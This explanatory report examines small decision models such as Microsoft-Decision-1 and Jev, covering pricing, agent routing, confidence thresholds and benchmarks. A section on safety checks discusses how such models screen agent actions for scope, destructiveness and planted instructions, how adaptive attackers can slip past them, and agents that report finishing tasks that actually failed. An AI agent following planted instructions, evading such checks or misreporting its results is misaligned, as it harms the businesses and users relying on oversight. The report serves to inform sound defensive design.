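Microsoft charges the same price per token as Jev, so its model would also cost about $40 here, apart from small differences in how the two models divide text into tokens. The cheapest LLM in the table costs six times as much.

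Whether the sixfold price difference matters depends on how much a mistake costs. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 97 out of 100 on Benchmark Heaven's measure of intelligence, compared with 90 for Jev, but it costs $202 more per million decisions. If a person needs a minute to correct a wrong answer, and that minute costs the company 50 cents, Luna makes up its extra cost by avoiding 404 mistakes per million decisions, an improvement in accuracy of only 0.04 percentage points.

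A low price alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a decision model for work where people have to correct the errors. Price matters more when mistakes do little harm and the volume is enormous, as when a company scores every line of a log or every post on a social network. At a billion decisions a day, paying $40 per million instead of $242 saves $202,000 a day.

### Paying for the same document fifteen times

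The cost of a request with several questions depends on both the price per token and how the provider counts tokens. Some providers charge for the shared input once, while others process each question separately and charge for the whole input each time.

Let the input have *S* tokens and let each of *n* questions have *q* tokens. The customer pays for

- S + nq tokens if the provider bills the input once, and
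- n(S + q) tokens if it bills the input for every question.

Artificial Analysis compared input token use on AA-Paperclip, a test in which models answer 15 questions about each document. Drex Max, which charges for the document once, used about 9,000 input tokens per document. GLiDE v1.2, a decision model from Fastino, charges for the document again with every question and used about 63,000.

The difference of 54,000 tokens comes from 14 extra readings, so the average document must have roughly 3,900 tokens. The 15 questions together account for the other 5,100. The bill grows sevenfold rather than fifteenfold because the provider charges for each question only once under either method. With longer documents or shorter questions, the ratio would be closer to 15.

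Across the whole index, GLiDE cost $780 per million tasks and Drex Max $102, although GLiDE's price per token was only a third higher. The LLM, GPT-6 Luna at "Max", cost $1,530, about twice as much as GLiDE and 15 times as much as Drex Max. Perplexity charges half as much per token for Decider Flash v1.2 as for Decider v1.2, but Flash cost nearly three times as much per task because its input is billed for every question.

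At Microsoft's price, a million documents from AA-Paperclip would cost about $378 with the first method and $2,646 with the second. It is unclear from the published price which method applies. Microsoft encourages developers in its documentation to put several questions about the same input into one request, and Artificial Analysis reports that most decision models bill the input once. These facts make the lower figure more likely but don't prove it.

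Customers can check whether Microsoft bills a document once per request or once per question, since every response includes the number of tokens used. A developer can send a 3,000-token document with one 100-token question, then send it again with that question and a second one of the same length. If the count rises from about 3,100 to 3,200, Microsoft bills the document once. If it rises to 6,200, Microsoft bills it twice, and a request with 15 such questions will cost about ten times as much as the price list seems to suggest.

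## How the scores are used to route, check and stop AI agents

An agent works in a loop. An LLM reads the task and plans a step, ordinary code carries it out with a tool, and the result goes back to the LLM, which plans the next step. Each turn involves small questions with a few possible answers, and Microsoft notes that one workflow can involve hundreds of them. A decision model is cheap enough to run on every one of these questions.

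Many developers already use Jev to select actions, models and tools, as well as to score and filter content, according to an analysis of 2,170 public software projects that call it. Rafe and Das (2026) cite this analysis in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*.

### Where the model sits in the loop

At the start of a turn, the application may need to choose a tool or an LLM for the job. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, Li (2026) tested Jev and an open-weight decision model called Laya at 11 decision points in agent software. The results for choosing a tool were very different from those for choosing an LLM.

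Jev picked the right tool at least 98.8% of the time, even from a list of 50. When Li filled the lists with similar tools, Jev's accuracy fell to 84.5%, mostly because several tools would have worked. Where only one tool was right, Jev picked it 98.9% of the time. Laya was right only 31% of the time with 50 similar tools. It allows 192 tokens for all the options together, so with 50 tools it reads about four tokens of each description.

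Li tested the choice of LLM on 400 requests. A small, cheap LLM had solved half of them, and only the much stronger GPT-4 had solved the other half. Jev chose the cheap LLM for 99.5% of the requests, so it was right half the time, no better than chance. This is probably because a tool's description explains what the tool does, whereas nothing in a request shows whether a particular LLM will get it right. Most of the requests were also multiple-choice questions, which a small LLM can answer correctly by luck, so nobody knows how well any router could have done. Developers can instead train a router for this one job, an approach that Rafe and Das trace to work such as a 2025 paper by Ong and colleagues.

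Once the LLM has planned a step, the application can check it before any tool runs. The check may be a single yes/no question, such as whether a tool call touches production data, the live data a business depends on. PyTorchKR takes this example from Microsoft's documentation.

Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026) describes a more thorough version. In one example, a user asks an agent to refund a damaged item that cost $45, and the agent proposes a refund of $450. The application sends Microsoft-Decision-1 the user's task, the material the agent read while planning, and the proposed action. It asks five questions in one request:

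- Three `noul` questions cover whether the action is within the scope of the task, whether it is destructive, and whether it follows instructions that someone planted in the material.
- A `score` question rates the risk from low to critical.
- A `choice` question asks for a verdict: allow, ask a person, or block.

Code then compares the answers with fixed thresholds and allows the action, blocks it or asks a person. Microsoft says 95% of requests finish within about 125 milliseconds if the application runs in the same region as the model.

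After the tool runs, the agent may have enough information to continue, or it may need to search again or hand over to a person. Microsoft suggests using the model for this choice too, but Li's results are a reason for caution. In 400 cases with real search results, Jev and Laya each recognised fewer than 40% of those where the answer was missing. In such cases, an agent that relied on either model would usually continue without the information it needed. Li recommends searching again when the relevance score is low, which is sensible because an unnecessary search does little harm.

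Repeating a request rarely changes the answer. When Li repeated 420 requests, only one of Jev's answers changed. A retry therefore needs to include new information, and the application needs a fixed limit on attempts, or the agent may keep retrying at the company's expense.

When an agent reports that it has finished, a decision model can check the result, but it can only judge what the application shows it. Microsoft tested 12 models on tasks whose results it could verify in a database, and 79,853 of 121,680 runs failed. In about two thirds of the failures, the log still showed that the agent had called a tool that changes something, that the last tool had returned no explicit error, and that the agent had signalled it was done. A decision model that reads only the log has little chance of catching such failures. To catch them, the application has to look up the actual record, and then a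 simple comparison in code may be enough.

### The price of a mistake sets the threshold

In all these places, the application has to turn a probability into an action. It usually acts if the probability meets a threshold and sends the case to a person if it doesn't. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026) calls this confidence-gated routing. Rafe and Das trace the idea to Chow's 1970 rule for balancing errors against abstentions.

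Let *L* be the cost of a wrong action and *r* the cost of a review. Assume that a right action costs nothing and that the reviewer catches every error. If the answer is right with probability *p*, acting on it costs (1 − p)L on average, while a review always costs *r*. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p)L < r, or p > 1 − r/L

If a wrong refund costs $50 and a review costs $2, the threshold is 1 − 2/50 = 0.96. At a probability of 0.97, acting costs $1.50 on average, so the application saves 50 cents by skipping the review.

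This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 refunds a probability of 0.97 but is right on only 90% of them. The application acts on all of them because the expected loss of $1.50 each is less than the $2 cost of a review. The actual loss averages $5 each, or $5,000 in total, while reviewing them all would have cost $2,000.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer misses a fifth of the wrong refunds, a review prevents an average loss of $40 per wrong refund instead of $50, and the threshold falls to 0.95.

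When a mistake is very expensive, the rule requires a more precise probability than any model is likely to produce. If a wrong command could do $50,000 of damage and a review still costs $2, the threshold is 0.99996. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study that used Jev to classify police crash reports, found that Jev's probabilities have only two decimals, so the only value above this threshold is 1.00. In Islam's banking test, Jev's answers at 1.00 were right 97.5% of the time. At that rate, acting without a review would cost $1,250 on average.

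More decimal places in the scores wouldn't solve the problem. A threshold of 0.99996 allows one error in 25,000, and a developer would need far more than 25,000 labelled cases to confirm that the model's error rate is that low. It is simpler to have a person approve every such command, or to forbid the command in code.

How much work a threshold saves depends on how well the model separates safe answers from doubtful ones. Researchers on selective prediction measure this as the share of decisions that software can automate at a required accuracy. Jothi (2026), in *Beveridge*, reports that a decision model with 0.4 billion parameters could automate 76% of decisions about operations documents at 95% accuracy. None of the five LLMs compared could automate any at that accuracy, although the best of them got 91.1% of all answers right, against the small model's 93.0%. Jothi developed both the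 model and the benchmark, so others need to confirm the result. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), a University of Bonn test on 37 datasets, provides some independent support for the approach, because it found Jev's choice probabilities well calibrated and good enough for selective prediction.

An accuracy of 95% isn't high enough to automate the refunds. At $50 each, mistakes would cost an average of $2.50 per refund, more than the $2 for a review. A company should therefore work out the accuracy it needs from its own costs.

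The application can also send doubtful cases to a stronger model instead of a person. Rafe and Das describe a study by Ibrahim and Zaki in which Jev passed its low-confidence items to an LLM. The combination did at least as well as the LLM alone and cost much less.

Li found a much smaller saving when Jev screened requests before an LLM reviewed them for safety. Jev cleared about a third of the requests, which cut the LLM's bill by 23.9%. But running Jev cost about a fifth as much as having the LLM review everything, so the total saving was only 4.3%. The main benefit was speed, as cleared requests took about 0.3 seconds instead of several. The first version of Li's study left out Jev's cost and reported the saving as 23.9%.

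### Twenty decisions in a row

Delay and error build up when each decision depends on the one before. In Srivastava's example, 20 such decisions at 100 milliseconds each add two seconds. If the 20 questions can be grouped into five requests, the delay is about half a second.

If an agent makes 20 decisions in a run, each decision is right 97% of the time, and errors are independent, about 46% of runs would contain at least one wrong decision (1 − 0.97²⁰).

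| Accuracy of each decision | All 20 right | All 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 97% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 61% |

In practice, errors tend to cluster. Suppose 90% of runs are routine, with 99.5% of decisions right, and 10% are unusual, with only 74.5% right. The average accuracy is still 97%, but about 81% of runs are now free of errors, while almost every unusual run contains at least one error. With an average accuracy of 97%, the share of error-free runs can range from 40%, if no two errors fall in the same run, to 97%, if they all fall in the same few runs.

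Jev's choice of LLM in Li's test is an extreme case of clustered errors. With 50% accuracy and independent errors, a model would make 20 right choices in a row about once in a million runs. But Jev nearly always chose the cheap LLM, so it would usually get all 20 right in a run of easy requests and nearly all wrong in a run of hard ones.

One mistake can also cause others. If an agent opens the wrong customer's record at step three, it bases every later decision on the wrong facts. The 54% figure still holds as long as each decision is right 97% of the time when all earlier ones were right, because a run fails at its first mistake. But later mistakes can add to the damage, so checks early in a run are especially valuable.

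A developer who measures accuracy one decision at a time will miss all of this. The share of complete runs that end correctly is more useful, measured separately for routine and unusual tasks.

### Rules first, then the model

Developers can reduce the number of decisions that might go wrong by using code for every decision that a fixed rule can settle. Microsoft has published two worked examples of this approach.

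In Microsoft's sales demo of 22 October, which compares a scoring formula with real answers from GPT-4o and Microsoft-Decision-1, the representative starts with four possibilities:

| Customer | Potential value | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Apex | $76,000 | Wants a demonstration of something the product can already do |
| Summit | $210,000 | Wants some features that the product may not have |
| Coastal | $158,000 | Has asked for no contact until 23 October |
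| Permit applicant | $3.1 million construction project | May not be the customer with a similar name in the company's records |

Sorting by the largest number would put the permit applicant first, though nobody knows how much software the applicant would buy. Code therefore checks identity, evidence and contact restrictions before the application accepts a recommendation from either model. The application then uses the formula and the models to choose which of the remaining customers to approach and how. The formula uses the size of the deal, the territory's shortfall against its sales quota, whether the customer has asked for a meeting, and whether the customer needs a missing feature.

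All three methods gave the same result in this scenario. The models overrode the formula only in the second scenario, where Summit had funding and Apex didn't. But the two models differed in an earlier run, where GPT-4o suggested contacting Apex and Microsoft-Decision-1 suggested doing more research first.

The demo's author concedes that extra fields, such as a customer's readiness to buy, might have fixed the formula. If a company can record such facts in its database, a formula is cheaper and anyone can see why it ranked one customer above another. A model is more useful when the facts are scattered through notes and emails.

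Shipping companies receive many such notes. Microsoft's *From Events to Decisions* (2026), published on 19 November, describes a hypothetical company that has to decide what to do about shipments at risk. Code takes the latest event for each shipment and applies the first rule that matches:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Required data is missing or invalid, or the event is dated after the cutoff for the analysis | Invalid |
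| The event is more than five minutes older than the cutoff | Stale |
| The shipment has arrived | Resolved |
| Medicines have definitely been outside their temperature range | Hold |
| No delay of an hour or more, no weather or capacity problem, and no expected breach of the delivery agreement | No action |
| There is a risk, and notes or other evidence are attached | Send to the model |

Only shipments in the last row reach Microsoft-Decision-1.1. It reads the attached evidence and recommends holding the shipment, speeding it up, rerouting it or leaving it alone. The application stores the rules' results and the model's recommendations in separate tables, so an investigator can later tell whether a decision came from the rules or the model.

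The rules need testing as much as the model does. If the code applies them in the table's order, medicines that got too warm in transit count as "resolved" once they arrive, because the arrival rule comes before the temperature rule. A shipment at risk with no evidence attached may match none of the rules. The company is hypothetical, so the example shows a design but provides no evidence that the model's recommendations are good.

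### Can a score stop a dangerous action?

The main argument for using a decision model as a safety check is that the alternatives have drawbacks. Microsoft argues in the post about the refund check that having a person approve every step defeats the purpose of an agent, and that a second LLM adds seconds of delay. A decision model is fast and cheap enough to check every action. It also can't run a command or leak a document, so if hostile text misleads it, the worst it can do is return the wrong number.

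Even an imperfect check helps. If an agent proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 steps and the check catches 90% of these actions, only one step in 10,000 does harm. But the company loses this benefit if it trusts the check so much that it lets the agent attempt ten times as many dangerous tasks.

The evidence on how much such checks catch is mixed and comes from models other than Microsoft's. In Li's tests, Jev let through 25.5% of harmful requests and Laya 81.5%. Some of the labels were doubtful, so the real figures may be better. Jev detected 91% to 93% of hostile instructions hidden in documents and raised no false alarms on the same documents without the instructions. Laya detected only about half.

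A fixed set of test attacks probably understates the danger, because real attackers can adapt and try again. If each attempt has an 8% chance of getting past the check and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 57%. The check also reads the same material as the agent, so text that misleads the agent may also mislead the check.

Microsoft's design addresses part of this problem by keeping the user's task separate from the material the agent read, so that the model can compare the proposed action with what the user asked for. Developers could also ask whether the action is within scope in a separate request that leaves that material out. In the refund example, the model would need no other context to spot the mismatch between $45 in the task and $450 in the action. A line of code that rejects any refund above the order's total would be safer still.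 TypeSafe warns that Jev can't do arithmetic, so it would be unwise to depend on a similar model to compare amounts.

Another objection is that the model gives no reasons for its scores. Developers can log and audit a number such as 0.94, which Microsoft counts as an advantage, but after an accident the log shows only that the score was on the wrong side of the threshold, and an investigator has to work out why. Asking the model several narrow questions helps a little, since a low score for scope suggests a different problem from a high score for planted instructions.

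The developer also has to think of every danger in advance. An agent might send a customer the right refund notice but include another customer's address. That action would be within the scope of the task, destroy nothing and follow no planted instruction, so it might pass all three yes/no checks. Adding a question about personal data may not fix this. Jev raised a false alarm on 63% of texts from which Li had removed the personal data, and Li recommends tools that search for names and number patterns instead. Adding more options to a question can also lower accuracy. Rafe and Das mention a study of agents by Wu and Lim in which this happened mainly on decisions about authorization and risk.

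The hardest problem is overconfidence on unfamiliar cases. When Jev chose between LLMs in Li's test, it was right half the time, but its expected calibration error of 0.477 implies that the probabilities it gave averaged nearly 0.98. A threshold only stops answers whose probability falls below it, so an application with a threshold of 0.96 would have acted on most of Jev's answers.

One response is to let the model abstain. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, 2026) proposes small models that each serve a single organisation, such as one that routes court communications through an organisation chart. The choices include "none of these" for letters that fit no department. Training on one organisation's decisions should also make unfamiliar cases rarer. But the option helps only if the model picks it when it should. Jev and Laya recognised only a low share of missing answers, which suggests that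 general models often won't.

Human review catches some of what the model misses, and Microsoft's restrictions already forbid leaving decisions on matters such as credit or healthcare to the model alone. But the check can also raise many false alarms. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the check flags 90 of those along with 2% of the harmless ones. People then have to review about 20,000 actions to find the 90, or more than 220 for each harmful one. At $2 per review, stopping each harmful action costs about $450. That is cheap if the action would have deleted a customer database, but reviewers who see 220 harmless cases in a row may start approving actions without reading them.

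Companies therefore need to test the whole arrangement, including the rules and the reviewers, on their own data. Representative examples, which Pogorelec says Microsoft recommends, are a poor test of a safety check on their own. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing no harmful actions. Developers have to deliberately collect or construct many harmful examples. Even if the check caught all 300 out of 300, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 1% of harmful actions like the ones they tested.

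## What outside tests found, October and November 2026

Few outsiders tested Microsoft-Decision-1 in its first weeks, so much of what outsiders learned about decision models came from tests of its rivals. The October results for Microsoft's model are all for the original version, because version 1.1 came out on 18 November.

### Recognising that the right answer is missing

In *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*, Zinner (2026) tested whether decision models decline when none of the listed answers is right. Zinner ran the test for Future Shock, an AI newsletter looking for ways to use such models in its own work. The 18 October comparison covered Microsoft-Decision-1, Jev, Perplexity's Decider, and Cloudflare's Clef and Clef Flash.

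In one test, Zinner left the right answer off the list and added the option "none of these". All the models except Jev, which didn't take part, picked "none of these" every time, even when Zinner reversed the options or gave them unfamiliar labels. This agrees with Microsoft's finding that reversing the options never changed its model's decision. But Zinner's questions were simple, and order matters most when two options are nearly tied.

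A second test offered two ways to decline: "the answer is missing" and "there isn't enough information to answer". An application should react differently to each. In the first case, an agent has to propose other actions, and in the second, it has to find out more. Each model got 12 cases of each kind:

| Model | Recognised that information was lacking | Recognised that the answer was missing |
|---|---|---|
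| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Clef Flash | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Decider | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Clef | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

This is encouraging for Microsoft, since Jev and Laya recognised fewer than 40% of missing answers in Li's tests with real search results. But Zinner's cases were easier, and there were few of them. A model that misses 22% of such cases would still get all 12 right about 5% of the time. The lead over Decider could also be luck. If two models are equally good and make three errors between them, one of them will make all three a quarter of the time. Clef's eight errors are too many to explain this way.

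Zinner also gave the models a rule and some facts, and asked whether the facts were enough to apply the rule. Microsoft's model and the other three newer models gave higher scores to the cases with enough facts more reliably than Jev did, and Clef Flash was the most reliable.

Future Shock tested whether a decision model could sort its incoming news. Its earlier process had marked 79 of 220 old stories as important, and Zinner counted how many of those each ranking put in the top half. A random order would put about 40 there. Jev put 49 there and Decider put 56, while ranking by two scores that Future Shock had already stored put 57 and 64 there. In a later run on 169 stories, the newsletter's current JavaScript rules found 50 of 59 important stories and Jev found 39. Zinner gives no news results for Microsoft's model.

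The comparison somewhat favours the existing methods, because Future Shock's own process supplied the labels and the best stored score may have used information the models didn't get. Still, Future Shock had no reason to switch, and other companies with working rules may find they have no reason to either.

### Seventh of 14 on JevBench

Benchmark Heaven measured Microsoft's model on 10 October, the day after its release. According to PyTorchKR, the model came seventh among 14 decision models that run as online services and stay within set limits on cost and response time. It scored 70.8 on "Capability", compared with 73.5 for OpenAI's Decisions and 77.1 for Jev. In Microsoft's own tests, however, the model had beaten Jev on accuracy by 1.2 points.

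Capability presumably measures only the quality of the answers, because the limits already cover cost and speed. It is not the overall JevBench Score, which PyTorchKR does not give for Microsoft's model.

The overall score combines four scores from 0 to 100, for intelligence (I), calibration (C), speed (S) and cost (K), where a higher K means a cheaper model. Benchmark Heaven takes their geometric mean:

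JevBench Score = (I × C × S × K)^(1/4)

In September, Jev scored 90.4 for intelligence, 82.7 for calibration, 83.3 for speed and 52.0 for cost. Its JevBench Score, the geometric mean of the four, was 75.4. A single weak score lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 97, 90 and 78 on the first three but only 28 on cost. The ordinary average of its scores is 73, but its JevBench Score was 66.2, which put it in eleventh place.

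Visitors to the site can change the weights, and the winner of the September test changes with them:

| Weighting | First place | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| All four equal (official) | Jev, 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Without calibration | djev, about 77 | about 73 |
| Cost 60%, intelligence and speed 20% each | Laya, about 78 | about 64 |
| Without cost | GPT-5.6 Luna, about 88 | about 85 |

Jev came first largely because Benchmark Heaven counts calibration. Without calibration, the winner is djev, a model from a company called Maisa, which describes djev's probabilities as uncalibrated in its own documentation. Laya wins if price matters most, even though it scored 63 for intelligence to Jev's 90. The right weighting depends on the use, so a company that sorts log files should choose a different one from a company that screens refunds.

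The test is also fairly small. The September version had 534 questions, 220 of them hard, and Jev got 74.1% of the hard ones right. With 220 questions, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. If the October test was a similar size, Microsoft's model and OpenAI's might be equally good, but Jev's 6.3-point lead over Microsoft's model is probably too large to be chance.

### What the Decision Index measures

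Artificial Analysis published version 2 of its Decision Index on 8 November. Version 2.1, which followed within days, has the same six parts and weights:

| Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Paperclip | 30% | Answer 15 questions about each of 1,500 documents |
| EvalSafe-O\*NET-AA | 15% | Make judgements about workplace documents |
| AA-Omniscience-Decision | 15% | Answer knowledge questions or decline |
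| HLE-MultiChoice | 15% | Answer very hard exam questions or decline |
| AA-Symmetry | 15% | Give the same answer to differently worded versions of a question |
| When2Call | 10% | Decide when to call a tool |

On its page for version 2.1, Artificial Analysis lists Microsoft among the companies whose models it charts, but the text doesn't give Microsoft's score or the version tested. Microsoft was on the list by 17 November, a day before version 1.1 came out, so the model listed then was presumably the original.

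All parts except AA-Symmetry use the Decision Score. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives its chosen answer, and let *c* be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score for one question is

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 and is right, it scores 50 × (1 + 1 − 0.01) = 99.5. If it is wrong, it scores 50 × (1 + 0 − 0.81) = 9.5. A more hesitant model gains a little less from right answers and loses far less on wrong ones:

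| Probability | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 92 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 99.5 | 9.5 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 |

Averaged over a whole test, this equals 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score). A model therefore can't score well if it is well calibrated but usually wrong, or often right but badly overconfident.

The formula fits the way applications use probabilities. Suppose an application acts on an answer only if *p* is above a threshold *t*. A right action gains 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, so acting breaks even on average when the chance of being right is *t*. Nobody knows which threshold a customer will choose, so Artificial Analysis averages over all thresholds. The average value is *p* − *p*²/2 for a right answer and −*p*²/2 for a wrong one. Multiplying by 100 and adding 50 gives the Decision Score. An application that passed every question to someone else would therefore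 score 50.

In version 2, the best decision models were Nace AI's Drex Max v1.1 and Fastino's GLiDE v1.2, which both scored 73, followed by Mammoth 27B from Base Labs at 72. GLiDE scored slightly higher than Drex Max on the accuracy measures, 60 to 58, but Drex Max was slightly ahead when calibration was included.

Two LLMs, GPT-6 Luna (76) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (77), scored higher than all of them. But both were far slower, and Haiku cost $6,240 per million tasks, about 60 times as much as Drex Max.

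### 97% of answers, 63% of documents

AA-Paperclip shows a much larger difference than the gap between 73 and 77. Its documents include résumés, receipts, invoices and research papers. For each one, the model makes five decisions and extracts ten facts, and it passes only if all 15 answers are right. Drex Max got 97% of individual answers right and passed 63% of the documents, while Haiku got 99% right and passed 92%.

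If each answer has a 97% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 15 are right is 0.97¹⁵, or 63%. Drex Max's errors therefore seem to have been spread across the documents instead of clustering in a few difficult ones. This makes them harder for a company to catch, because a person who checks only a few unusual documents will miss most of them.

The 97% also averages over two kinds of work, extracting details such as an invoice number and making decisions. Drex Max got all ten extractions right on 88% of documents but all five decisions right on only 71%. If errors were independent within each group, it got nearly 99% of individual extractions right but only about 93% of individual decisions.

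Artificial Analysis multiplies the 15 probabilities to get the model's confidence in a whole document, so slight overconfidence on single answers compounds. If the correct probability for every answer is 0.97, confidence in the document should be 0.63. A model that gives every answer 0.99 instead has a confidence of 0.86, and a developer who believes this figure will expect 14% of documents to contain an error when the real share is 37%.

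At its reported accuracy of 83.5%, Microsoft's model would answer every question correctly on only 58% of three-question support tickets, if its errors were independent.

Haiku costs about six tenths of a cent more per task than Drex Max, averaged over the index, and gets 29 more of every 100 documents fully right. If people have to repair the errors, Haiku will usually be cheaper. The comparison changes if an application needs an answer in less than a second or needs only one of the 15 answers.

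### The same question in different words

AA-Symmetry uses 440 variations of 120 questions, made by reordering the options, swapping their labels or negating yes/no questions. In version 2, Mammoth 27B picked the same answer across all variations for 99% of questions, compared with 91% for Drex Max, 88% for GLiDE and 67% for Clef.

In version 2.1, a question scores zero if the top option changes between its forms. Otherwise, the score falls as that option's probability varies more between forms. For *K* options, Artificial Analysis converts the option's probability in each form to (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), which is 0 for a random guess and 1 for certainty, then subtracts the range of the results from 1. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in one form of a yes-or-no question and 0.8 in another, the converted values are 0.8 and 0.6, and the score is 0.8, or 80 out of 100.

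This formula doesn't measure correctness, so a model can score 100 by always giving the same wrong answer. It can also score well by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis attributes Mammoth's high consistency to how often the model responds, with high confidence, that it doesn't know. Mammoth's 99% is not directly comparable with the 91% of a model that declines less often.

Other testers found the same weakness. Bennett (2026), in *Decision model benchmark*, compared eight decision models for Arize, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems. The leading models had similar accuracy, but most changed their answers when Bennett reversed the question. Benchmark Heaven found an extreme case in a small copy of Jev built on Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller relative of Microsoft's base model. The copy judged 72% of yes/no items correctly with the options in one order and 21% in the other. Guessing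 would give about 50%, so the model was mostly following the position of the options.

None of these figures covers Microsoft's model, and its perfect results in Zinner's simple test suggest that it is more robust than those figures indicate. Without needing any labelled answers, a developer can check this cheaply by sending a few hundred real requests twice, with the options reversed the second time, and counting how many decisions change.

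### The default threshold can hide a good model

*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) looked at how developers turn scores into decisions. It used 100 logs of an AI agent that deals with people who want to rent an apartment. People had marked each log as a pass or a failure. Failures included botched bookings and cases where the agent should have handed over to a person. Six decision models then gave each log a probability of containing a failure: Jev 1.13, Decider 1.1, Liquid's d1 and d1-ultra, Clef Flash and OpenAI's Decisions. The test did not include Microsoft's model.

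By default, the services flag a log if its score is at least 0.50, and many developers never change this setting. In an invented example from Husain and Saha, a model scores every failure 0.40 and every good log 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 separates them perfectly, but the default flags none of the failures. Clef Flash had a similar problem in Zinner's test. It was the best at ranking answerable cases above unanswerable ones, but it scored all 120 answerable cases below 0.5, so the chosen cutoff rejected them all.

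Lowering a threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged logs that contain a failure, and recall is the share of failures that the model catches. Husain and Saha combined them into the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and looked for the threshold that gave the highest score. For an automatic alert system, they also wanted precision and recall to be at least 80%. Only Decider, d1-ultra and OpenAI's Decisions could reach this, and OpenAI's model separated failures from good logs best.

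Tuning the threshold helped those three less than it helped d1 and Clef Flash, which still missed the 80% minimums. A better threshold can recover performance lost at the default, but it can't separate good and bad logs that have the same score.

It would be wrong to conclude that a model is badly calibrated just because 0.50 isn't its best threshold. The F1 score can also be written as

F1 = 2 × failures caught / (logs flagged + all failures)

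Flagging one more log adds 1 to the bottom of the F1 fraction. If the log contains a failure with probability *p*, flagging it also adds 2*p* to the top on average. Flagging the log therefore raises F1 whenever *p* is more than half the current F1. A perfectly calibrated model with a best F1 of 0.84 should use a threshold of 0.42.

Husain and Saha treat calibration separately and write that it can make the scores more useful as estimates of confidence. Calibration doesn't replace tuning. Temperature scaling leaves the scores of yes/no questions in the same order, so a developer who has already found the best threshold will catch the same failures as before.

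To avoid overestimating performance, developers should choose the threshold on some of their labelled logs and test it on the rest. Husain and Saha suggest five rounds, each testing on a different fifth of the logs. Even so, 100 logs is a small sample. If half of them contained failures, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a model that just missed the 80% minimum may be as good as one that just reached it.

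### Why the rankings disagree

The unofficial Jev Decision Index, which is separate from Artificial Analysis's index, is run by Apolinário, the Hugging Face engineer behind the tracker of Jev copies. He has published the scoring code. The index covers only Jev and open models, so it leaves out Microsoft's closed model. On 5 October, when the index used 38 benchmarks, Jev scored 57.91 points, ahead of every open model. JevBench also counts speed and cost, and Jev ranked third on it at about that time, behind Cygnet and Winnow-12B, according to *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리*.

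Two weeks later, Jev was 13th of 174 on the index, with a newer version and a different set of tests. The Stochastic Parrot's *Jev Decision Index* (2026), a machine-written audit, found that public benchmarks made up only 20% of the main score by then. Private tests of the same skills made up 50%, and private tasks in new subject areas made up 30%.

Artificial Analysis also raised the private share of its index from 25% to 45% to guard against developers gaming the benchmarks. As with Microsoft's private benchmarks, outsiders cannot check the private questions and answers.

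The audit compared the index's main ranking with one based on the public benchmarks alone. The overall order was almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.979 (1 would mean identical). The same model came first, and seven of the top ten stayed in the top ten. But the typical model moved six places, and one moved 35. Jev was 20th on the public benchmarks alone, so the private tests helped it. This could be because some of its open rivals had adapted to the public benchmarks, though a single model's move is weak evidence of that.

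The choice of tasks also affects the ranking. One of the six parts of Artificial Analysis's index is based on a benchmark by TypeSafe, which competes with most of the companies in the ranking. Another 30% of the index consists of knowledge tests and very hard exam questions, on which a small model does best by declining to answer. TypeSafe itself advises asking Jev only what a knowledgeable person could judge in a few seconds.

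Subquadratic's Snap 1.3 took first place among decision models with a score of 77, according to Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026), published on 7 December. It scored higher than the previous version on the hard exam questions, even though its accuracy there fell from 9% to 2%, because declining to answer scores about 50 and a confident wrong answer scores close to zero. Snap 1.3 attempted only 22% of these questions, down from 50%, so its wrong answers fell from 41% of the total to 20%.

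A model that declines more often may be an improvement for safety checks, because a person can take over, but it could be worse for a company that wants to automate as many decisions as possible. When comparing models by this index, it therefore helps to look at how many questions each one attempted as well.

Many neighbouring models in these rankings also differ by too little to matter. The Jev Decision Index puts models with similar scores into shared ranks, but The Stochastic Parrot found two models 0.05 points apart in different ranks. A company could need about 3,000 labelled cases of its own to tell a model that is right 92% of the time from one that is right 90%. If two models are that close, price, speed and where the provider processes the data are better reasons to choose one of them.

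## November 2026: grading other AI systems in Foundry Evaluations

Developers who change an AI agent need to know whether the new version is better. Having people grade its responses is slow and expensive. Microsoft considers it nearly impossible for people to do continuous evaluation, in which a company keeps grading an agent that customers are already using. Developers therefore often use an LLM judge instead. On 18 November 2026, Microsoft announced a public preview that lets developers use Microsoft-Decision-1 for this grading in Foundry Evaluations, the part of Foundry for testing models and agents.

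### How LLM judges work and where they go wrong

Automatic tests traditionally compare each output with a stored reference answer. This works for arithmetic, but an agent can settle a refund request in many acceptable ways. Jaloza (2026), in *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations*, argues that reference answers capture only a limited range of what agents produce, and recommends reusable rubrics that subject experts refine over time. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response. According to Microsoft's *rubric evaluators* documentation, an LLM judge reads the rubric and the response, then assigns a score and writes a reason for it.

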